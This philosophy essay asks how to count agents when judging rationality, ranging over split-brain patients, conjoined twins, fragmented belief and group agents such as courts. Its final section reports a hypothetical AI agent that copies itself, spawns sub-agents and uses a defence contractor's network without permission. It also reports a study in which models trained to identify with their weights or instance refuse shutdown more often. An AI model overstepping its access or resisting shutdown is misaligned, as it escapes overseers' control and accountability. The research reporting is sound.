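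Unusually, the review by de Haan and colleagues has authors from both sides of the dispute. They agree that the operation breaks up much of perception. Most patients can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field match. Yet wherever a light flashes in the visual field, patients can report that it flashed and where, in words or with either hand. They can also tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. Outside the laboratory they behave much like anyone else, and they say they feel unchanged.

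In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic picture more directly. They asked two patients, whose scans confirmed a complete cut, to detect a stimulus, locate it, match its orientation, name it, and match it to a picture. As expected, the patients could not compare stimuli across the two sides. But they did equally well with a single stimulus whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even on trials where they were confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga objected that the hemispheres might be giving each other hints, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Pinto's group replied that such a hint could hardly carry more than the answer to one yes-or-no question, and that most of their tasks required more information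 than that.

In a follow-up, *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) showed DDC, one of the two patients, pairs of shapes and asked whether they were the same. He beat chance when both shapes were on one side, but not when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the trials with a shape on each side and on only 21% of the others, and he said the trials with a shape on each side were easier. In a second experiment, DDC saw a shape and then a symbol, sometimes on the other side, indicating whether to report the shape. He could combine information from the two sides in this task. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the operation destroyed a fast, automatic way of joining the two halves of the scene and spared a slower, deliberate one.

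We can criticise DDC's confidence without knowing how many agents he is. In the first experiment he gave all his answers aloud, and they were no better than guesses. If he is one agent, he was overconfident. If his speaking hemisphere is an agent by itself, that agent was overconfident too, because it had seen only one of the two shapes.

The newest results support the classic picture. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) gave five bedside tests to three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and to a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a patient's finger without the patient seeing, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on either that hand or the other. Guessing would be right 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the patient.

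| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ's result is hard to dismiss, but some of the others rest on very few trials. NR named three of five objects placed in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as no better than chance, while they count BT's four of five as better than chance. NR also followed spoken instructions and copied block patterns about equally well with either hand. Pinto's group ran many more trials, with an eye-tracker, but on only two people. Patients differ in what they can do and may learn to compensate for the damage over the years, so both groups may be right about the people they tested.

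Even if we knew everything about TJ's brain, our judgment of her rationality would depend on whether we counted one agent or two. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing. But in the touch test she located touches on that hand without difficulty. Although these were separate tests, together they make it likely that part of her brain registered the object while she denied it was there. If TJ is one agent, and if registering the object amounts to believing it is there, her beliefs were contradictory. If each hemisphere is an agent, one correctly believed that something was in the hand, and the other, which got no sensation from that hand, reasonably believed that nothing was.

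De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that might help. The patient would choose freely among four options and show the choice by imagining something different for each, while a scanner picked up the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres regularly chose differently, that would be strong evidence against a single mind. But someone could accept the result and still describe the patient as one agent whose halves had failed to coordinate. De Haan and colleagues also mention the possibility of two agents who share some but not all experiences and decisions, and even of a number of agents that isn't a whole number. At that point, the disagreement is about what counts as one agent as well as about the brain.

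### Twins joined at the head

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins, joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, Salisbury (2023) uses the twins to ask whether two people could share a sensation. It is unclear whether each of the twins' mental states belongs to only one of them, though nobody thinks that they are one person.

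One of two twins joined by a bridge of this kind might be looking at a jug on a table while the other, whose eyes are shut, bets that the table is empty. If nothing crosses the bridge, the bet may be reasonable. If the second twin gets a clear image of the jug, she has ignored her evidence. But she might receive enough information to start her hand moving towards the jug and not enough to say what is there. Then she is in much the same position as Joe with his cowboy hat, and it is hard to say whether the sight of the jug is part of her evidence or only her sister's.

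### The search for a criterion

A criterion of identity at a time would determine when two mental states belong to one agent. The simplest candidate is the body, so that each living human organism is one agent. This gives a quick answer for TJ, but conjoined twins can make organisms as hard to count as agents. It also gives an odd answer when one body has two separate systems of belief. The philosopher Eric Olson imagines a human with two personalities, one active on even days and the other on odd days. Suppose the first has learned that a road is closed, and the second, who hasn't, believes it is open. The bodily criterion implies that one agent has contradictory beliefs. But neither personality could discover the contradiction by thinking harder, and it isn't clear what either has done wrong.

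If we have to guess, it is sensible to presume that there is one agent per body until someone proves otherwise, but this leaves open what would make the guess correct. Rethink Priorities' *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* adopts a similar presumption about conscious subjects when asking whether an octopus has one mind or several.

Another way to count agents is to count streams of consciousness, but the leading theories of consciousness disagree about split-brain patients. According to Integrated Information Theory, consciousness belongs to the parts of a system that exchange the most information, so cutting the corpus callosum should produce two conscious agents. According to Recurrent Processing Theory, one mind can experience information that it never brings together, so the patient may still have a single consciousness. Even if this were settled, the criterion would leave out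 most of what people believe. A man thinking about lunch still believes that Paris is in France, and he can contradict that belief without ever becoming conscious of it.

A more promising approach is to look at how well the parts of a mind work together. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Elizabeth Schechter argues that split-brain patients have two centres of agency, and therefore two agents, because thought and the control of action divide along the line between the hemispheres. But division comes in degrees. BT's remaining centimetre was enough for him to pass every test, while other patients with a small remnant in the same place have passed some tests and failed others. Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold below which the brain cannot reorganise itself. But the threshold for passing a test of touch need not be the threshold for being one agent. A patient who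 can connect the two sides for vision but not for touch would presumably be one agent for some purposes and two for others.

Schechter observes that the patients' speaking hemisphere says "I" about whatever either hemisphere does. It may say "I didn't mean to do that", but never "she did it". Schechter suspects that this is much of what makes the patients seem so ordinary. But their use of "I" is weak evidence that there is only one agent, because patients can be badly wrong about themselves. When TJ tried to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand, she couldn't even make a square, and said there was something wrong with her vision. Then she switched to her left hand and completed five of six patterns correctly.

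Carol Rovane counts agents by their commitment to fitting their attitudes together, which makes rationality part of the test for being one agent. Without a requirement like that, none of these candidates gives a single count that we have to accept.

### Counting them all

Hedden proposes that we stop looking for the one right count of agents. He compares his view to mereological universalism, the doctrine that any collection of things makes up a further object, such as one consisting of the Moon and your left shoe. We don't usually notice such objects because we have no use for them. Hedden thinks there are likewise many agents that we don't usually notice. We can then count TJ as an agent and also count an agent in each of her hemispheres. TJ may be incoherent while both of the smaller agents are coherent, and there is no further question about which verdict is the real one.

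Thinking about duplicates gives some support to the idea that part of an agent can itself be an agent. Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, mainly discusses stretches of a person's life, but he notes that a similar argument applies to parts of the body. There could be a person exactly like the part of Dietz that includes everything except his nose. That person would be an agent, which suggests that the part is already an agent too.

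One reply is that nothing counts as an agent if it is part of a larger agent. On this rule, TJ would be an agent but her hemispheres would not. But if surgeons removed her left hemisphere and the right one carried on as before, the right one would become an agent without any change in how it worked. The rule also implies that, if a partnership can be an agent, people stop being agents when they become partners in one. Dietz adds that we can define a property just like agency but without this restriction, and it is then unclear why we should care more about agency than about that property.

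Still, Hedden's view allows some very strange agents. Ten people are having dinner. Five believe the restaurant takes cards and five believe it doesn't. If every collection of one or more of them is an agent that believes whatever its members believe, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 agents at the table. The 31 collections drawn entirely from the first five people have consistent beliefs about the cards, as do the 31 drawn entirely from the other five. The remaining 961 have contradictory beliefs. If the diners also disagree about a few more topics, nearly every collection of two or more will be incoherent.

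This makes "there is an irrational agent at the table" almost always true and almost never interesting, which a pluralist can accept. Similarly, if universalism is true, a nearly empty room contains an enormous number of objects, but knowing this doesn't help someone find a chair. None of the diners has to change her mind because of the 961 irrational collections, since the requirement they violate applies to them and not to her.

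A more serious problem with the comparison is that the weight of an object made of the Moon and a shoe is the sum of the weights of its parts, but it isn't obvious that a collection of people gets beliefs in the same way. A jury doesn't believe in ghosts just because one juror does. An agent also makes choices, and the ten diners make none together until they start to discuss the bill. Before then, the collection has no options by Schwarz's test, because it makes no decision that its attitudes could produce.

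So universalism about objects doesn't by itself make every collection of diners an agent. A pluralist could say that a collection is an agent only if its parts work together closely enough to produce decisions. This still counts the two hemispheres as agents but excludes most collections of diners. It also brings back some of the hard questions about how closely the parts must work together, but these matter less than before because the answers no longer have to identify exactly one agent in TJ's skull. I think this more modest pluralism is easier to defend than one with a contradictory agent for every odd sum of people, though it gives up part of the analogy with universalism.

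### Choosing by purpose

Either version needs some way to decide which agents to talk about. Hedden's answer is pragmatic, since it depends on what we use words like "irrational" for. We often use them to get someone to think again or to warn other people not to rely on her. If the ten diners are strangers at separate tables, pointing out that they disagree about the cards does neither. If they are about to share a bill, the same remark could save them some embarrassment, and it makes sense to address it to the whole table. Easwaran and Stern would reach much the same verdicts, but for a different reason. On their view, the strangers are under no pressure to be coherent. A pluralist who counts the strangers as one agent has to say that this agent is incoherent but that nobody has any reason to care.

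In TJ's case, what to treat as the agent depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to know whether TJ's left hand has any feeling should trust what the hand does over what TJ says about it, and so has a reason to consider the hemispheres separately. Someone who wants to correct TJ by talking to her has to consider which hemisphere will understand. Her left hand obeyed only 4 of 12 spoken instructions but copied all 9 gestures she was shown, so her right hemisphere probably understands little speech. Spoken criticism would mostly reach the left hemisphere, which received no sensation from the hand and so could not have ignored any. A bank that lends TJ money needs to deal with the whole person, because either hand can spend it.

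In one sense, whether TJ is irrational doesn't depend on who is asking. The doctor and the bank can agree that the whole is incoherent and that each half is coherent, just as the engineer and the owner of the sorting machine could agree about each other's verdicts. They differ in which agent they mean by "TJ". Once they have made that clear, the verdict doesn't depend on what either of them wants.

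People often argue about blame before they have agreed on a purpose, and then the choice of agent can decide the argument. Suppose a man promises his wife in the morning not to drive after drinking, but that evening, while drinking, he is sure he is fit to drive. Told that his beliefs conflict, he replies that the cautious and confident parts of him are separate agents, each perfectly coherent. This division may even help his wife predict what he will do at the next party, but it doesn't help her decide whether to accept his promises, because she needs the one who promises to control the one who drives. She can reject his excuse by appealing to the purpose of a promise. Hedden's approach works well here because that purpose is clear. If the couple disagreed about the purpose too, knowing that there are many agents would not tell them whose purpose should take priority.

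The pragmatic answer also helps less when someone is deciding what to believe. A person who notices a conflict between two beliefs needs to know whether she has to give one of them up or has only discovered that somebody disagrees with her. She can't wait for an evaluator to decide what counts as the agent. She could consult her own purposes, but to do that she must already assume which purposes are hers.

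### One mind in fragments

The man with the glass in his hand could also be one agent whose beliefs don't all guide him at once. Egan defends this way of describing people in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Philosophers usually represent a person's beliefs at a given time with a single object, such as one set of credences, and use it to explain everything she does on the basis of those beliefs. Egan argues that no single object can do this for ordinary people.

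Egan's best-known example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan describes how such a person might behave. When someone asks him the way north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street, but along the track if he is on the train. To get from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on. Each habit makes sense given some of his beliefs, but no consistent map of Princeton explains all of them.

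We could allow the single object to contain contradictions and list all three beliefs. But the list doesn't explain why Lewis relies on one belief in the street and another on the train. Allowing contradictions also wouldn't help with Egan's other cases, in which nothing is inconsistent. In one, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Her first response is puzzling if she has a high credence that it was Gretl, and her second is puzzling if she has a low one. In another case, a power cut turns off a man's television, so he goes upstairs to check his email on a computer that needs the same electricity, and he slaps his forehead when it doesn't start.

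On a fragmented model, a person has the information but can use it only for some purposes. This also fits TJ well. She could use information about the object in her left hand to guide that hand, but not to talk about the object. If that were enough to make her two agents, Lucille and nearly everyone else would be two agents as well. Fragmentation therefore weakens any argument that infers a second agent merely from a failure to share information.

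Fragmentationism also explains the slap on the forehead better than pluralism does. When two people find out that they disagree, neither is usually embarrassed by the inconsistency between their views. The man at the computer is embarrassed because he already knew that the power was off and failed to use what he knew. If we describe him as two agents, one who knew about the power cut and one who went upstairs, then neither agent failed to use what he knew. A pluralist can also count the whole man as an agent and criticise him, but the fragmentationist says we should have treated the whole man as the agent from the start.

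Calling someone fragmented doesn't tell us how to judge his rationality, and Egan treats that question as an open problem. Lewis's belief about the street may fit with everything he uses alongside it, so we might judge each fragment separately and find nothing wrong. Or we might judge him as a whole and say that he should have compared his beliefs. We would then have to decide how much comparing is reasonable, since nobody has time to check every belief against every other.

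The fragmentationist must also explain what makes two fragments parts of one mind. Otherwise, we could describe the ten diners as a single agent with ten fragments, and we would face Hedden's question about identity at a time again. Perhaps fragments belong together if the person can combine them by thinking. Lewis could do this by picturing the whole town. Lucille needs a prompt, but she recognises the name once she hears it. TJ is much less able to do this. To tell her speaking hemisphere what is in her left hand, she has to look at the object or pass it to her right hand, which is roughly what two people would have to do.

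## Using rational unity to decide who the agent is

A set of beliefs, aims and choices has rational unity when it fits together as one point of view should. Suppose Lewis notices that his three beliefs about Princeton can't all be true. He has to give one up. If he held only two of them and a stranger on the train held the third, he could keep both and let the stranger go on believing the third. Perhaps all three beliefs are his because he has to reconcile them. On this proposal, we look for attitudes that fit together, or ought to, and count them as one agent's, rather than finding an agent first and then checking whether its attitudes fit together.

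We might be able to use rational unity to decide which fragments belong to one mind. But if coherence is what makes something an agent, it is hard to see how any agent could be incoherent.

### Making sense of people

A man is standing at a bus stop at midnight. He might want to go home and believe that a bus is coming. Or he might want to get wet and believe that bus stops attract rain. Either pair would explain why he is there. We prefer the first explanation because it fits with everything else we suppose about him, including that he knows what buses are for and would rather stay dry.

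Philosophers call the rule behind this preference the principle of charity, on which we interpret people so that their attitudes mostly fit together and mostly make sense by our own standards. In the essays collected as *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson argues that having a mind at all requires some degree of rationality, because an attitude gets its content only from its place among other attitudes. Someone who didn't think that buses moved or carried people would have no beliefs about buses, rather than strange ones.

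To take Dennett's intentional stance toward a system is to predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to take her undefended queen, though she knows nothing about its program. Dennett holds that the stance is justified if the predictions are good.

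Both views suggest a rough method for finding an agent's boundary, which is to try several boundaries and see which one gives attitudes that make sense together. A spectator who suspects that two people share the chess account is using this method.

Splitting an agent never makes the fit worse. We could divide Lewis into three believers, each with one belief about Princeton and no contradictions. But we could then predict very little, because explaining an action takes at least one belief and one desire together, and usually many more. So coherence has to be balanced against something else. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a survey of ways to tell artificial minds apart, describes one attempt by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict well from coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system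 too finely, though how finely is too finely remains a matter of judgement.

### Dividing a mind to explain irrationality

Charity also makes it hard to describe anyone as irrational. Omar judges that, all things considered, he should get up and catch his train, but he stays in bed. Philosophers call this weakness of will. We can explain it by the warmth of the bed. If the warmth is a reason that makes staying there sensible, he isn't irrational. If it is only a cause, like a cramp in his leg, then staying in bed is something that happened to him, and he isn't irrational either.

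Davidson's solution starts with a case involving two people. A gardener who wants her neighbour to visit grows a beautiful flower, and the neighbour, wanting a closer look, comes in. The gardener's wish caused the neighbour's desire without being a reason for it. This isn't puzzling, because the wish and the desire are in different minds. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one mind if it has parts. Omar's desire for warmth is a reason to stay in bed. It also causes him to set aside his principle of doing what he judges best, without being a reason to do so. For Davidson, this marks a boundary between two parts of Omar's mind. Henden quotes Davidson's rule in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*: "The breakdown of reasons-relations defines the boundary of a subdivision".

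But a part of a mind needn't be an agent. On the reading of Davidson that Henden finds most natural, the part is just the desire for warmth and the beliefs that support it, and it may last no longer than the lie-in. The parts Sebastian Gardner describes last longer, because each is organised around one of the person's more or less permanent goals. Of the three, only David Pears treats the parts as centres of agency that can plan. On his view, the part that wants warmth might distract the rest of Omar from the timetable, or invent reasons for taking a later train. We could then call this part a successful agent and the rest of Omar its victim. On the other two views, Omar is the only agent, and he is irrational.

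Henden doubts that we need to divide the mind into parts. The gardener's wish works indirectly, by way of the flower, and Omar's desire may also work indirectly, by leading him to ignore his principle. A desire can work through several steps like this without the mind having separate parts. Davidson himself mentions someone who hums a tune to remember a name. The humming causes the memory without being a reason for it, but nobody concludes that the person has two minds.

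Ota (2005), in a Japanese paper on explaining irrational beliefs, objects that the division seems inconsistent with Davidson's holism, his view that attitudes depend on one another for their content. If we separate Omar's desire for warmth from his other attitudes, it may no longer be a desire for warmth. Davidson calls the parts only semi-independent, so Omar's two parts could share most of what he knows about beds and trains, but the division explains less the more they share.

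Henden's simpler account seems good enough for Omar. Davidson's idea is more useful when somebody holds contradictory beliefs. He distinguishes believing a contradiction, which hardly anyone does, from believing each of two contradictory claims while keeping them apart. A mother may believe, when she counts the money, that her son took some of it, but believe that he didn't when she talks to him. Something must keep her from considering the two beliefs together. Egan's fragments would also do this, and they don't require a desire that causes the separation.

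### Rovane's criterion

Davidson divides a mind where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Rovane (1997), in *The Bounds of Agency*, argues instead that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a point of view. She concludes that several human beings could form one person, and that one human being could contain several persons. For Rovane, a person is an agent that can reflect on its reasons, so the criterion isn't meant for dogs or thermostats.

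One of Rovane's examples is her philosophy department at Columbia, which once reviewed its doctoral requirements. Rovane wanted no standard requirement beyond the dissertation. Some of her colleagues wanted two foreign languages, and others wanted a serious course in logic or a set of examinations. If they had voted on each item, the results might not have made a sensible programme, and the only reason they could have given a student for it would have been the results of the votes. So the department pooled everything its members thought relevant and tried to work out what would be best given all of it. For example, a language certificate may be worthless unless the standard is high, but meeting a high standard takes time away from philosophy. If that was a reason not to require a language, the department had to consider whether it was also a reason not to require logic. Rovane helped to work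 through such questions, which she would have ignored if she had been deciding alone.

On her view, the department became an agent by doing this. People who deliberate want to know what is best all things considered, and the commitment determines which things are to be considered. For the department, these were all the points anyone had raised about the doctorate, but not the members' mortgages.

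The commitment can also cover less than one human life. Rovane imagines a girl from a traditional immigrant family who attends an elite high school in New York. She reasons from one set of considerations at home and another at school, and none of her projects requires her to combine them. Rovane thinks she may literally be two agents, and that neither need be at fault. If she later takes on a project that requires her to coordinate her whole life, such as having both a career and a family, she may become a single agent. On this account, a human being can contain several agents, one, or none. Someone who always acted on the desire of the moment, and never cared whether his desires fitted together, would not yet be an agent.

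In *Rationality and persons*, Rovane describes overall rational unity as the single overarching requirement of rationality. An agent meets it in part by avoiding contradictions and circular preferences. Rovane therefore counts fewer groups as agents than a pluralist who counts every collection of people as one.

### How a unified agent can be irrational

Omar seems to be a counterexample, because he judged that he should get up but didn't. If an agent exists only where attitudes are unified, then one agent judged well, another stayed in bed enjoying the warmth, and neither was irrational. We could treat every other failure of coherence the same way, as evidence of more than one agent rather than of irrationality.

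Rovane replies that the commitment to unity determines where one agent ends and another begins, even if unity isn't achieved. Someone has this commitment if she thinks she ought to make her attitudes fit together and criticises herself when they don't. If Omar lies there annoyed with himself, he is one agent who is failing by his own standards. The schoolgirl may believe at home that her grandfather's word settles a question and at school that nobody's word settles anything. She has some commitment that covers both beliefs if the conflict bothers her when a teacher points it out, but not if it seems no more her business than a disagreement between two friends.

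This answers the objection, but it seems to excuse some people too readily. When a landlord sets the rent, he believes that his tenants could easily afford to pay more. When they complain about the heating, he believes that they are too poor to move out. The conflict has never troubled him. If self-criticism is the test, he may be two agents with nothing to correct, and he avoids the charge of irrationality only because he is complacent.

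Rovane could say that the landlord has a project, running the building at a profit, and that both beliefs bear on it. Having this project commits him to making the beliefs fit together, even if he is too comfortable to notice. That gives the right answer about the landlord. But the account now relies on the project instead of self-criticism, so we need to know whose project it is.

Bayne (2000) makes a similar point in a review of *The Bounds of Agency*. According to Rovane, a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate. I ought to resolve conflicts among my own thoughts, but I needn't resolve all my disagreements with you. So I must already know which thoughts are mine to find out which ones I ought to take into account. Bayne also points out that a tune running through someone's head usually has no bearing on anything she is deciding, so on Rovane's account it would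 belong to nobody. This objection matters less for judging rationality, since nobody is irrational for having a tune in her head.

To escape the circle, we would have to identify a commitment before identifying its owner. We could try to do this with Rovane's account, because she denies that there is an owner behind the thoughts. On her account, the commitment consists in relations among the thoughts, which refer to one another as bearing on a common project. An observer could therefore start by recording which thoughts come up together when a question arises and which change when two conflict. In the landlord's case, the observer could find that his beliefs about rent and heating both guide what he charges and what he repairs, without assuming that the beliefs belong to one agent.

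Suppose Nell and Joan run a ferry. When Joan reports a problem with the engine, Nell changes the timetable. When their plans clash, both regret it and put it right. The observer's record shows thoughts in two heads that prompt and correct one another for the sake of one project. This could be a group agent or two agents who cooperate well. Rovane recognises the difference. A parent who helps a child learn ballet has a reason to help, but doesn't thereby take on the project of learning ballet. To apply this distinction to the ferry, though, we have to know whether Nell treats Joan's reasons as her own or as facts about Joan, and we were supposed to use the record to work out whose reasons they are.

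So we can partly identify a commitment before we identify its owner, but not completely. This need not be a problem for Rovane. Davidson's interpreter has to work out the man's beliefs and desires together, because each depends on the other, and perhaps we have to identify commitments and agents in the same way. That is a reasonable view of what agents are, but it is less helpful to a passenger who has missed the ferry and wants to know whether to complain to Nell, to Joan or to the firm.

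### Three judges and a builder

A court of three judges has to decide whether a builder owes damages. He owes them if he had a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q).

| | P: valid contract | Q: he broke it | P and Q: he owes damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view is inconsistent because it accepts P and Q and rejects their conjunction. If the judges are the only agents, nobody has violated a coherence requirement, and the bottom row is just a count of votes. If the court is an agent and the row records its beliefs, the court is irrational even though all its members are rational.

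On Rovane's criterion, we can't tell from the table alone whether the court is an agent. We also have to know what the judges do next. If they announce the three totals and do nothing more, there was no commitment to making the answers consistent. If they have to publish reasons that later courts can rely on, they can't leave the totals as they are.

One repair is to vote on two of the questions and infer the answer to the third. This always gives a consistent result, but the result depends on which two questions the judges vote on:

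| Questions put to the vote | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, and Q | Yes | Yes | Yes (inferred) |
| P, and the conjunction | Yes | No (inferred) | No |
| Q, and the conjunction | No (inferred) | Yes | No |

In every row, the court overrules a two-to-one majority on the question whose answer it infers. The builder pays only in the first row. Rational unity requires the court to change something, but it doesn't determine which of the three consistent points of view the court should have.

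Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011), had earlier proved that other voting rules have the same problem. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent opinions that members may hold, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* reports Pettit's claim that certain groups come under overwhelming pressure to make their conclusions consistent as a set. A court that ignored its own past reasons, for instance, would soon be useless to anyone who wanted to predict its decisions.

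List and Pettit conclude that groups which respond to this pressure can be agents with minds of their own. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) quotes their aim of showing that group agents are "unified rational agents over and above their individual members". The court in the first row fits this description because it holds that the builder owes damages, even though two of its three members think he doesn't.

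Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects the inference from voting results to group agency that can't be reduced to the agency of individuals. He argues that it relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine what the group intends. The builder's case gives this doubt some support, because anyone who knows how the judges voted, and on which questions, can work out the court's answer, even though it differs from the majority view on damages. List and Pettit can grant this and still say that it is simpler to predict the court from its published reasons than from its members' opinions. That supports treating the court as an agent in Dennett's sense more strongly than it supports the claim that the court is something over and above the judges.

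### What happens to the members

Judge 2 signs a judgement that the builder broke his contract, though she privately thinks he didn't. List and Pettit hold that human beings remain agents whatever groups they join, so for them she is one agent who sometimes speaks for the court and sometimes for herself. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) makes the members' agency part of its account of the group. A group agent must act flexibly as its goals require, guided by an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice. The members follow this guidance intentionally, though not always voluntarily, which enables the group to make and honour commitments. On this account, signing is Judge 2's own intentional act, even if she signs reluctantly.

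Rovane thinks this is unstable. If the court really is an agent, then the thoughts that Judge 2 has while reasoning from the court's premises belong to the court. The rest of her thoughts make up another agent, which is slightly smaller than a human being. Rovane allows one possible exception, drawn from Rousseau, for a political community that exists solely to protect the life and liberty of each citizen. Each citizen could pursue the community's aim as a means to her own, so she would not have to divide into two agents. This exception does not cover courts and orchestras, because they have other purposes.

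Neither side calls Judge 2 incoherent. List and Pettit distinguish asserting something on behalf of a court from believing it, while Rovane attributes the belief and the assertion to different agents. They disagree more over responsibility. List and Pettit want members to remain answerable for what they contribute to a group. Rovane replies that holding members answerable often leaves the group unchanged. Some scientists left the atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience, but when a member leaves a group in this way, the group may carry on as before.

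Rovane's claim about the members doesn't follow from her criterion alone. Judge 2 might be committed to making her work in court fit with the rest of her life, and might resign if it didn't. Her thoughts about the builder would then fall under her own commitment as well as the court's. To rule this out, Rovane also needs the premise that one thought can't belong to two points of view at once. She argues that it is hard to see how it could, but her opponents can accept her criterion and reject this premise.

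Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, rejects Rovane's criterion, using a case that should suit it much better than a court does. Alfie and Bettie, a couple living about a century from now, have connected their brains with implants. Each can correct the other's thoughts and move the other's body, and they think only in terms of "we". Bettie concludes that they don't need bread, but Alfie's evaluation immediately corrects this to "we do". Bettie then decides that the body near the shop should fetch some, and Alfie's legs start walking. We can retell this as the story of a single agent that changed its mind and used one of its two bodies. There seems to be only one point of view here and, by Rovane's criterion, only one agent.

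Roelofs accepts that the couple is an agent but denies that Alfie and Bettie have stopped being agents. The connections that make up a point of view come in degrees. Messages between the brains will probably be slower and less reliable than messages within each brain, so each brain will have its own cluster of closely connected thoughts within the larger whole. If Alfie values speed and Bettie values certainty, Alfie may jump to a mistaken conclusion before Bettie has finished checking. Saying that Alfie was hasty, as well as that the couple was, helps explain the mistake. Roelofs concedes that if the implants left no such clusters, there would be less reason to count the parts as agents.

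Rovane could answer that we want the concept of an agent to know whom we can talk to and reason with. Nobody can talk to Alfie alone, because Bettie hears every word and helps form the reply. Roelofs agrees that this is one purpose of the concept, but says explaining behaviour is another. For that purpose, it would be arbitrary to rule out agents within agents just because we don't usually talk that way.

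Roelofs's argument is stronger for the judges than for the couple. When Judge 2 reasons for the court, she uses the same memory of the law and the same habits of thought as she does at home. Her reasoning in court is therefore connected far more closely to her reasoning at home than to anything in Judge 3's mind. If closeness of connection marks out an agent, Rovane's boundary divides a single agent. Rovane can reply that distinct agents often share many beliefs, but each of them has a separate copy of a shared belief, whereas a precedent that Judge 2 forgets is lost to her both in court and at home. On this point, it seems better to agree with Roelofs and with List and Pettit that the judge is a whole agent even while she works for the court. We can still accept Rovane's idea that the court became an agent when its members committed themselves to giving consistent reasons.

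### Artificial agents with no obvious body

People who disagree about Judge 2 can agree on which body is hers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, consider cases where even that is unclear. In their story, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents to inspect the router. Three months later, the FBI explains that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and no system admits to approving the connection. It is unclear whether the eighteen identical agents were one actor or eighteen, or whether the systems together formed a single actor.

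Arbel and colleagues think two legal questions need answers in such cases: which human is behind each action, and how to sort AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They call the second the problem of thick identity. They want such units because a fine deters bad behaviour only if it obstructs the goals of whatever behaved badly, so fining a different system with different goals would deter nothing. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

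Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its actions would count in law only if they carried a secure digital certificate. An AI manager would control the certificate and could give other systems limited permission to use it. Because the A-corp would hold the money and computing power its managers need, the managers would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. In the long run, Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that respond to legal penalties.

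As in Rovane's view, the agent comes into being through efforts at coordination. But here the efforts result from incentives and competition, and nobody has to believe that the company ought to be coherent. The proposal also avoids the circularity that Bayne found, because the certificate determines which actions belong to the A-corp, however muddled its goals are. A badly run A-corp is therefore still one company and can be incoherent. The claim that A-corps would become coherent is a prediction about institutions that don't yet exist.

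Others also use coherence to identify artificial agents. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that an AI system should count as an agent only if it has some unity of purpose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are hard to judge by this standard. Beckmann and Butlin report that a model as a whole behaves too differently across conversations for one coherent set of beliefs and desires to predict its behaviour. Much of the philosophical literature therefore favours treating the model as it runs in a single conversation as the agent. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the mind is partly a matter of the persona the model adopts.

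A different approach is to change how a model describes itself and see whether its choices change to match. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) took five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and trained five versions of each. Each version learned a different answer to what "I" refers to: the model's weights (its learned parameters), the instance now running, the whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The training data for each version was 1,200 short dialogues that described what the model was and when it would cease to exist. A second AI system checked that the dialogues expressed no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

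Hao and Ho then described situations to the models and asked them to choose among options, sampling 64 answers to each situation from each version. In some situations, a maintainer proposed to end one thing, such as the weights or the running process, and keep everything else. In others, the maintainer proposed to shut the model down and hand its work either to an identical system or to an unrelated one. The averages over the five models were:

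| Trained to identify with | Change in refusals to end that thing | Says an identical system "is me" | Accepts replacement by an identical system | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running instance | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
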